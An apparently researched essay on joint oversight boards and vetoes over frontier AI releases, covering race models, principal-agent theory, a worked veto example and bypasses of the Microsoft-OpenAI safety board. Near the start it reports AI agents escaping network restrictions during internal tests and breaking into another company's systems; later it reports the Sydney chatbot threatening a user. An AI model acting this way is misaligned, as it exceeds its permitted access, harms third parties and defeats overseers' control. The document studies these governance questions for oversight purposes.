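# Joint oversight boards as a restraint on a leading AI developer

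## What is a joint oversight board, and whom is it meant to restrain?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each decides largely for itself how much risk to take with them. Those decisions also affect investors, who have money at stake, and rivals and governments, which have to respond. A model can also hurt people who never bought it or heard of it. The developer controls the model even though all of these parties may disagree with the developer about whether it is safe enough.

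One proposed remedy is a joint oversight board, a standing body in which two or more parties with separate interests share a formal say over a developer's decisions. Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up an early example, the Deployment Safety Board, in 2021. Microsoft told the British government in 2023 that the board reviewed new models before their first release.

The leading developer is the company or state project with the most advanced models, so it has the most to lose from a delay. A partner shares in the developer's gains or risks and has some formal say over what it does. A veto is a member's right to stop a decision alone. External harm is damage to people who are not parties to the decision.

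The problem is hard because most of the people a release could harm have no seat on any board. Two companies that both profit from a release can sit on a board together, agree to it and leave everyone else worse off. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, lists among the risks of severe harm a model contributing materially to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses.

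### Which decisions, and who takes them now

A board could govern three main decisions. The developer first decides whether to start a large training run, the months of computation that produce a new model. It then decides whether to use the finished model inside the company, for example to write code or help train the next model. Last, it decides whether to release the model to customers or the public. OpenAI's framework has roughly the same division, and under it the company may approve continued development, internal use or deployment once it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

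AI systems can cause harm before they are released. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got past network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode in arguing that release is only the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions. By then the developer has chosen which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. A board with authority only over releases could not have controlled the internal use that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

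In an ordinary company, shareholders elect directors, the directors appoint the chief executive and watch over the company's risks, and the chief executive runs the business. Most AI developers leave the decision to go ahead near the bottom of that chain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)

An assessment of twelve developers' published safety policies found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less on that criterion, and in most cases the chief executive kept wide discretion over whether to proceed.

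Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the result. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the chief executive, or a person designated in his place, makes the final judgement on whether a model is safe enough to release. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October 2026 that the board of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now has a two-member safety and risk committee. But Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on a dangerous release.

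### Four kinds of partner

The parties that might share these decisions fall into four groups.

1. Commercial partners and investors supply money, computing power or customers. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) lists what investors can do, from complaining to management to suing the company or replacing its directors, but money does not always buy a vote: Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a public sale of shares, describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners.
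2. Trustees or a nonprofit parent hold power for the sake of a stated mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees who are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors.
3. Competitors understand the technology and would all suffer if one company's accident discredited the industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum to share research and good practice, as Anthropic announced, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that three of those companies were planning a standards body of their own.
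4. Allied governments have citizens whom a foreign model can harm, and usually little authority over the foreign company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called in July 2026 for an international forum under American leadership, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

### Advice, review and veto

Boards with the same title can give partners very different amounts of power. If partners have only a right to advise, the developer can ignore their opinions. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) want a company to answer such opinions publicly and obey its overseers' formal decisions. Both sit on the Oversight Board that Meta launched to review its handling of content on its social networks. A duty to answer makes advice more awkward to ignore but doesn't require the company to follow it.

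Review goes further, because the developer has to show somebody its evidence. According to Anthropic's record of changes to its safety policy, its trustees have been able since April 2026 to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, its published assessments of how dangerous its models are. The trustees also approve the choice of reviewers, but neither right lets them stop a release.

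A binding veto restrains a developer. OpenAI (2025) stated that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the committee's safety concerns were resolved. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general later confirmed the committee's authority to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. That authority matters because a committee that could only enforce the company's thresholds would be limited by the choices of whoever wrote them.

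A seat on a board gives a partner less power than a veto. If seven members decide by majority, a partner with one vote can lose every time. Rosenbacke and colleagues illustrate a veto with a rocket launch, where the controllers ask each station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, whether or not the other stations agree. The power to choose directors is also weaker than a veto, at least at short notice. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the LTBT cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, because it acts through the directors it elects. Trustees who learned on Monday of a release planned for Friday would have to persuade or replace those directors in time to stop it.

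A body can also start with the power to review and later gain a veto. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers should voluntarily submit their models to a new standards body for review up to 30 days before release. He added that passing the assessment could later become a condition of selling in the United States. That condition would give the body a veto over sales there.

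A veto is of little use to people who cannot tell when to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that oversight is now split between the companies, which build models and decide whether to stop, and independent evaluators, who can examine the models and warn of problems. They treat a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. This seems a little harsh on a new committee that has not yet had reason to stop a model, but it is the right attitude for an outsider who has only the committee's charter to judge by.

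### Two ways of doing without a partner

Joint oversight is one of three modes of governance for AI developers. The other two are self-governance, in which a developer sets its own rules and can change them, and unilateral regulation, in which one government sets binding rules for the developers under its jurisdiction.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a detailed example of self-governance. The company calls it a voluntary framework and separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it declines to promise to do alone. Its reason is a collective action problem: if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic concludes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. This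 conclusion is striking in a self-governance policy, even though a company has an obvious interest in rules that also bind its rivals.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). His position has some merit, since a developer knows its own models best and can act without waiting for an outside committee. But the same company also decides when its rules have become too expensive. In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of directors. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, however, it carries no penalties and puts no agency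 in charge of compliance.

Governments can compel developers through regulation. California and the European Union each impose duties on developers that operate there, and according to TechCentral, the American government's shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 showed that it could switch off a leading model overnight. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. But while a government can bar a foreign model from its own market, it has much less power over what a foreign developer trains or uses in its own country.

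The modes overlap. Hassabis's standards body would combine elements of all three, with the US government's backing, the developers' money and a board with a majority of independent experts. The OpenAI Foundation is a borderline case for a different reason, because many of its directors also sit on the board of the company it controls. The foundation and the company are formally two parties, but it is debatable whether they have separate interests, as the definition of a joint board requires.

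### Why the parties want different amounts of risk

Revenue is the most obvious source of disagreement. A developer has bills to pay and earns nothing from customers on a model it doesn't release. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. But a commercial partner with a share of the sales also wants the release, and a partner that sells computing power has a reason to welcome the next training run. Trustees without a financial stake are better placed to say no. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic does warn investors that its mission may lead it to delay or give up opportunities.

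The fear of being overtaken affects the leading developer most, because it has a lead to lose. A competitor on the same board benefits when the leader delays. The competitor may have an excellent safety argument for the delay, but it would have reason to argue for delay even if its argument were bad.

Liability, the duty to pay for damage, encourages caution, though often late. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. In that case, some investors were more careful than the company. No company can pay out more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little caution about the largest disasters.

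Reputation can make an established firm careful about a younger partner's product. Microsoft told the British government that after the joint safety review, it ran a further review of its own on models inside its products. This protected Microsoft's customers, but it is not evidence that Microsoft held OpenAI back from releasing anything on its own.

The effect of a developer's mission on its decisions is hard to predict. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty in safety and security decisions, where they must consider only the mission, as the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) emphasises. Even a sincere mission can favour speed. If a developer believes that the world is safer with responsible people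 in the lead, it will count losing its own lead as a harm to humanity. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone comes close to this reasoning.

A formal model can show how far apart two parties must be before a veto changes anything, but which party is more cautious is a factual question, and it is easy to get wrong. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose directors had no duty to increase profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, venture capitalists and the company's own staff pressed for his return, and he was back within a week. The episode shows a commercial partner backing the chief executive against the board that oversaw him. It does not prove that Microsoft wanted riskier models, because an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety,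 had prompted the dismissal.

The other partners can also fail to restrain the developer. Trustees may defer to the founders who chose them, and an allied government may want a powerful model for its own army sooner than the developer wants to supply it. To show that a board restrains a leading developer, one needs a case in which the developer held back because a partner objected and would otherwise have gone ahead.

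## When would a shared veto change what a leading developer does?

A veto changes a decision only if its holder would decide differently from the developer. Theories of races from economics and philosophy explain why a developer might take risks it would rather avoid, and theories of organisations explain why people with the right to refuse a decision so often agree to it.

### Trading safety for speed

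*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning by lowering its safety level, but this makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

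A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The reasoning is simplest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much capability counts. Winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. But with n teams, the team would have won anyway one time in n, and then the cut only adds danger, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain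 and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), so teams choose that level of safety, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Teams are less careful when they have more rivals or more enmity, and more careful when capability counts for more.

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins and its safety depends on its lead. With a gap of Δ over the runner-up, the leader chooses a safety of Δ/e, again up to 1. Putting μ = 1 into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

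| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster in every column. Surprisingly, the risk is higher when teams know about skill levels than when they know nothing, although at low enmity it can be safer for teams to know every team's skill than only their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut their safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

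A joint board could reduce enmity by giving each party a share in the others' success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same theory to a promise to share extraordinary profits. Teams might agree to such a promise because lower enmity can raise their expected payoffs. Under the paper's formula, if two teams know each other's capabilities and μ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises each team's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.44.

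But if rivals keep working while a board delays the leader, its lead, Δ, shrinks, and it has more reason to cut corners on its next system. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence that position in a race matters. It links unsafe choices to falling behind and to the opponent's behaviour, though these findings came from exploratory analyses of a short, artificial race.

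Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include people outside the race. A disaster is worth zero to the teams whether it ruins one company or a continent. Shared stakes make the teams more careful for their own sake, and outsiders benefit only to the extent that their interests coincide with the teams'.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

A later paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), follows three companies over time as each divides its computing power between research, safety and customers. Faster research improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all three. Each company therefore keeps the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds. As a result, a racing company accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the accumulated hazard by at least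 0.083 on Gan's scale. If the three companies decided together, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

Gan borrows a 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not offer it as an estimate. From there, a rule that bound all three companies would cut the chance to 6%. If only one company slowed to the same pace, its rivals would reduce their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power and the chance would fall to 57%, about 27% of the improvement from binding all three. Milder restraint by one company gives similar fractions, 28% and 30%. One shouldn't trust the percentages for catastrophe, but the comparison matters for boards because even a veto that worked perfectly on one developer would not bind its rivals.

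In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would voluntarily hold back. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. Whether they hold back depends on how high that risk is.

- When the risk is low, both firms earn more by racing than by keeping pace with safety. A board made up of the two would vote to race.
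- At intermediate risk, both would prefer to keep pace together, but each will race if it expects the other to. An agreement could change the outcome here.
- When the risk is high, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The intermediate region then covers effective disaster rates from 0.5 to 1. They count only the firms' losses, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also considered society's losses.

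### Why the holder of a veto may agree anyway

Unlike the firms in these races, a partner on a board may not know what it is choosing. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal, such as a board of directors, and an agent, such as the company's managers, can both investigate the possible projects. If the principal learns the facts, it picks the project it likes best. If only the agent learns them, the principal approves whatever the agent suggests, since choosing without the facts might turn out worse.

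E is the principal's chance of learning the facts, and e is the agent's (not the e used for enmity). The principal's best project is worth B to it, and the agent's favourite is worth αB to the principal on average, where α measures how closely their interests agree. The principal can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of investigating. If the principal learns the facts 20% of the time and the agent 90%, the agent gets its way in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) without any formal right to decide.

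Principals investigate less and approve more when they are overloaded or in a hurry. They hurry when a product is short-lived, because each week of checking takes away part of what it can earn. An AI model that will be out of date in a few months is such a product, so a partner has a reason to check it quickly before release, or not at all.

The agent also controls what information it passes on. Aghion and Tirole find that an agent shares information if it expects to gain more from a well-informed superior than from getting its own way, but withholds it when their interests differ sharply. This is a problem for a joint board, because the developer has the most reason to withhold information from the partner with the strongest reason to object.

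A partner who knows very little can still refuse to approve a model without test results. In the basic theory, an uninformed principal approves the agent's favourite project because it is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. That assumption fails for a dangerous release. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some project would harm the principal, and the agent has evidence that others can verify, the principal can withhold approval until the agent shows that its proposal is not the harmful one.

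Scrutiny also has drawbacks. An agent who expects a superior to overrule it puts less effort into finding good projects. If several principals share authority, their disagreements may make a veto more likely, or the agent may play them off against each other.

### A release worth $500 million

In a hypothetical case, a developer can release a model now or wait three months. Releasing early earns the developer $400 million and its partner $100 million. Waiting cuts the chance of a serious incident from 4% to 1%. An incident would cost the developer $5 billion, the partner $5 billion and other people $40 billion. The partner has a veto, and the reviewers estimate both probabilities correctly.

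Each company's expected loss is the chance of an incident multiplied by the $5 billion it would cost that company. Waiting lowers that chance by three percentage points, which reduces each company's expected loss by $150 million.

| Party | Gain from early release | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $400 million | $150 million | Release |
| Partner | $100 million | $150 million | Wait |
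| Other people | None | $1.2 billion | Wait |
| Everyone together | $500 million | $1.5 billion | Wait |

Without a veto, the developer would release the model. A partner with a veto would block the release, because it would gain $50 million by doing so. The developer would lose $250 million and other people would gain $1.2 billion, so the veto would produce a net gain of $1 billion.

A shared veto works because the partner's interests partly match the public's. Each party prefers to wait if that cuts the risk by more than its gain from early release divided by its share of the damage. Waiting is better for the world as a whole if it removes more than one percentage point of risk. The partner needs more than two points and the developer more than eight. Since the whole risk is 4%, the developer would release early even if three more months of work eliminated it. If waiting removed one and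 a half points, the partner would also approve early release, although the world would be worse off.

The size of the harm to outsiders doesn't affect the partner's vote. Even if that harm rises from $40 billion to $400 billion, the partner still needs more than two points.

The partner also needs an accurate estimate of how much waiting would reduce the risk. If it believed that waiting would remove only one percentage point of risk, it would expect a delay to save it $50 million but lose it $100 million, and it would vote to release. The developer could therefore get the partner's vote by persuading it that most of the safety work is already done.

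### How a partner comes to vote for release

The partner may also sell its vote. An early release leaves the developer $250 million better off and the partner $50 million worse off, so any payment between those sums would leave both better off than waiting. Together they gain $500 million from releasing early and would save only $300 million by waiting. Waiting would save $1.5 billion in total, but most of that would go to people outside the two companies. Once the companies can bargain, they will agree to wait only if waiting removes more than five points of risk, which is impossible when the total risk is four points.

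Such a payment could be a cheaper supply contract or a few more shares, and a judge might have trouble telling whether either was a bribe or ordinary business.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) similarly concludes that when cooperation speeds up racing developers' work, it increases the total expected damage unless a fee makes them account for the harm to others. In the invented example, the two companies jointly stand to gain $200 million from early release, so charging them just over that amount for it would stop the sale of the vote. Without a veto, the fee would have to exceed $250 million to change the developer's mind. When the vote is for sale, the veto therefore helps only by reducing the outside fee needed to deter early release.

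Often no payment will be necessary. If the partner stood to gain $300 million from early release instead of $100 million, it would weigh that against $150 million and vote for release. This is probably the more common danger with commercial partners. Shared stakes between rivals encourage safety by making winning less important, but shared stakes between a developer and its overseer make release more attractive to the person who is supposed to question it.

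### Ignoring the veto or leaving

If the partner maintains its veto, the developer can still release the model, either openly or by calling the release a test. It gains $250 million if nobody notices, so to deter this, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty has to exceed $250 million. The penalty must be more than $500 million if the chance of detection is 50%, and more than $2.5 billion if it is 10%.

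Taking away the profit may not be enough to deter a developer. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which a team that others catch ignoring safety loses its benefit from the market, because customers refuse its product. If the developer in the example lost its $400 million on discovery, a 50% chance of detection would cost it only $200 million on average, and it would still go ahead. The chance of detection would have to be above 62.5% to deter it.

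Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does a similar calculation for two countries that agree to pause AI development. In the illustrative figures, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and escapes detection, and 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and resumes the race. Cheating gains at most 0.7 over complying, and being caught lowers the payoff by 2.2 compared with escaping detection. A 32% chance of timely detection is therefore enough to deter a country that cares only about its payoff. At that rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, which is worrying if one success could be catastrophic.

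How quickly a breach is discovered matters as much as whether it is discovered. Computing power keeps growing during Gan's pause, so the time a country needs to catch up with the leader after secretly restarting falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a breach are fast enough at first but too slow later. With these figures, the agreement holds for about 19 months. Fudenberg and Koh find the same problem with models that a firm uses internally before release. The longer a firm can hide them, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, so at intermediate levels of risk, restraint holds only if the delay in discovery stays within a limit. They suggest embedding evaluators in the companies to shorten the delay.

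The partner must also be willing to carry out its threat. The countries in Gan's model are willing to, because a country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by continuing to wait. But if a commercial partner's only sanction is to end the relationship, it would lose its own share of future profits by doing so, and the developer knows this. If the sanction is instead a fine payable to the partner, the partner can waive it in exchange for anything above the $50 million that the early release costs it, which again lets the developer buy the partner's vote.

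The developer's remaining choice is to leave, by ending the agreement, finding another investor or setting up a new company outside the board's reach. This option limits what the partner can demand. A single veto costs the developer $250 million, so if it expects four like it, it would pay up to $1 billion to escape. A cost of leaving that looks prohibitive in one dispute may therefore be worth paying over several years. The developer may not need to leave, because a partner who fears losing the whole relationship has a reason to approve a doubtful release.

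A veto changes the developer's decision only if the partner stands to lose enough from the risk to prefer waiting, knows how large the risk is, and cannot sell its vote. The developer must also be worse off ignoring the partner or ending the partnership than complying. If any of these conditions fails, the developer releases the model early.

### What the example leaves out

Reputation could make a veto stronger than the sums imply. If customers and staff would punish a developer for overriding its safety partner, and this would cost it more than $250 million, the developer would obey even without a formal penalty. The partner can also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who do this, which preserves their subordinates' initiative.

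Repeated dealings can strengthen or weaken restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's theory, the threat of a future race helps sustain restraint today. But partners who meet every month can also trade favours, such as a vote now in return for better terms next year, and outsiders will find such trades very hard to see.

People may also sincerely care about strangers. If the developer gave other people's losses a little over a fifth of the weight it gives its own, it would wait even without a board. If only the partner cared, a weight of just over a sixth would raise the partner's price above the $250 million the developer is willing to pay. Fairly modest concern for others would therefore be enough, which is the best argument for giving the veto to someone other than an investor. But such concern is difficult to verify in advance, and people who want a seat on the board have every reason to claim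 it.

The example also assumes that waiting three months makes the model safer. In Gan's study of competing companies, delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime. If nobody learned anything from that research, slowing down would only prolong people's exposure to the danger. A partner who vetoes a release should therefore ask what the developer will do with the time.

Finally, counting the harm as $50 billion assumes that all of it can be priced. A payment can make up for lost business or a damaged computer network, but it can't bring back people who have died. If the incident might kill thousands, the partner's $5 billion is only what its shareholders would lose, and a partner that votes based on that sum ignores most of what is wrong with the release.

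## What happened to the safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared?

The closest real equivalent of the board in that example was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that Microsoft and OpenAI shared. Microsoft supplied the computers OpenAI used to build its models and put those models into its own products, so it shared in the gains and had a reputation to protect. OpenAI's board of directors, a separate body, could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but relied on him for much of what it knew about the company, including what the DSB had approved.

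Journalists and witnesses have described three occasions in 2022 and 2023 when someone bypassed the DSB or gave a false account of what it had approved or needed to see. The evidence is stronger for some parts of these accounts than for others, and no court has ruled on them.

### How the DSB was supposed to work

The main public description of the DSB comes from a document Microsoft (2023) prepared for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was supposed to go to the DSB for review before its first release or its use in other products.

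As evidence, staff from both companies wrote reports, which Microsoft calls artefacts, describing how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The reports drew on adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and on outside evaluations when the companies thought them appropriate. The review was partly meant to discover what the model could do. Microsoft's separate later review could also test the filters and other safeguards around the model in the finished product.

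Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up this process before any law required it and had used it on several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023.

On paper, the process addressed Aghion and Tirole's problem of the uninformed superior. Microsoft's staff helped write the evidence, so Microsoft didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

The companies have not disclosed who sat on the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), its voting rules or the penalty for ignoring it. Without knowing the voting rules, outsiders can't tell whether either company could veto the other's releases or whether the board could only advise. Microsoft has said that the board reviewed models, but not what happened to those that did badly. Journalists write that the DSB gave or withheld approval, which suggests that it had at least some formal authority.

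Microsoft's document also presents Bing Chat, the chatbot the company added to its search engine in February 2023, as an example of careful preparation. It describes testing with OpenAI, many further rounds of testing before a limited preview, and a gradual release with a cap on conversation length. It leaves out an earlier test on the public in India.

### The test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the DSB's approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation of Altman, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises their article, the users did not know they were using GPT-4.

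OpenAI's directors learned of the breach in India almost by accident. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which an employee takes one director, Tasha McCauley, aside after a meeting and asks whether she knows about "the breach". Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the reporters that "it just was kind of completely ignored".

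Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, had already published much the same story in an excerpt from her book on OpenAI, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* describes a third account, from *The Atlantic*, whose author interviewed more than 90 current and former employees. It lists a breach of the DSB's protocols among the subjects on which the directors thought Altman had not been forthcoming. These reporters probably spoke to some of the same people, so their articles aren't three independent confirmations, but they agree on the main facts, and Hilton gave his account under his own name.

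Fortune (2023) reported that, months before the public launch of Microsoft's chatbot, an early version known as Sydney told a user in India named Gupta "You are irrelevant and doomed" and called a threat to share screenshots futile. It isn't certain that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. After the launch, a similar conversation disturbed a *New York Times* journalist, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott has a point, because ordinary users do find faults that professional testers miss. But a user in India had already found this one, and a proper review beforehand could have asked who would read the complaints.

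Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who later testified about the breach in court, thought the model itself posed no great risk. thezvi disagrees in *OpenAI #12*, arguing that the test may have permanently affected later AI systems because its results entered the data that developers use for training. That is possible, but any such effect is hard to attribute to the Indian test in particular, since the public launch a few months later produced much more material about Sydney. Campbell's view seems more plausible. Even so, the companies had set up the DSB to establish that a model was safe enough before strangers used it, and a good outcome afterwards is no substitute for that check.

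Microsoft ran the test, but accounts of OpenAI's position differ. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against it, though the other summaries of the reporting don't mention this. A 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report, described in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, makes the claim more believable. According to that account, OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, but those warnings concerned the Bing feature in general. thezvi, working from Hagey's excerpt, writes instead that Altman allowed Microsoft to go ahead. Both could be true if OpenAI objected and then gave way.

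In the invented example, the partner was cautious and used its veto to hold the developer back. In India, the partner was Microsoft, which wanted to move fast because it had a search engine to improve. The risk fell on Bing users, who had no say. A joint board would have had to restrain Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

### Three enhancements and one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey reported this, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* and thezvi repeat it.

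Neither summary explains what had happened to the other two enhancements. The DSB might have rejected them, which would be the best sign that it ever restrained anyone. It might still have been considering them, or OpenAI might never have submitted them. It is also unclear whether OpenAI released them anyway. The claim against Altman is therefore that he gave the directors false information, not that he released two features the DSB had forbidden. He might have made an honest mistake about the status of the reviews, although the same directors came to believe that he regularly misled them.

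A director who hears that a second company has examined and accepted a controversial feature has less reason to ask about it. If that is false, the directors would have been better off without a joint board, because they would have known that nobody else had checked.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The third episode went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had sued in 2024. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), he accused Altman, OpenAI, its co-founder Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission.

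In a recorded deposition that the jury watched in May, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a conversation with Altman about a new model. AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* reports that she said he had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Hagey had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. In Hagey's account, which thezvi relays, the company's head lawyer denied saying this. McCauley also named GPT-4 Turbo in her deposition and said Altman had been dishonest about its launch, according to SarkariForms.

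Murati's evidence is the strongest because she testified under oath about what Altman had told her directly. She needed the lawyer's account to know that what he said was false, and the public has that account from Hagey's reporting. McCauley was a director rather than an executive, and she may have been repeating what Murati or others had told her.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo put this to Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit organisations, who replied that a board could not accept such conduct. Schizer was answering a hypothetical question and assuming the facts Molo gave him, so his answer is not evidence that Altman released the model without a review.

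It is also reasonable to argue that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a full review. The DSB's thresholds concerned capability, and a cheaper version of a model the board had already examined might not have crossed a new one. thezvi, who is very critical of Altman, calls the decision to skip the DSB "not crazy" and objects instead to the alleged lie about the lawyers. The thresholds are secret, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the model needed a full review. But the episode suggests that people inside OpenAI were deciding whether the model had to go before the joint board at all. If a developer can decide this alone, its partner may never get the chance to object.

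Murati was most likely talking about the deployment safety board (DSB) that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, though this isn't certain. Microsoft used that name for the shared board, and thezvi's summary of Hagey's account says that the disputed review was the joint one. But AInauten calls it "the company's deployment safety board", which sounds like an internal OpenAI committee, and Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* describes it only as a group that evaluates risky releases. If she meant an internal committee, the episode still reflects badly on OpenAI's safety process but isn't evidence of whether a partner can restrain a developer. The same doubt doesn't apply to the Indian test or the three enhancements, because those reports explicitly mention a body shared with Microsoft.

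### What the trial settled

The verdict was based on the time limit for suing, so it did not settle whether Altman had lied about the review or who had permitted the test in India.

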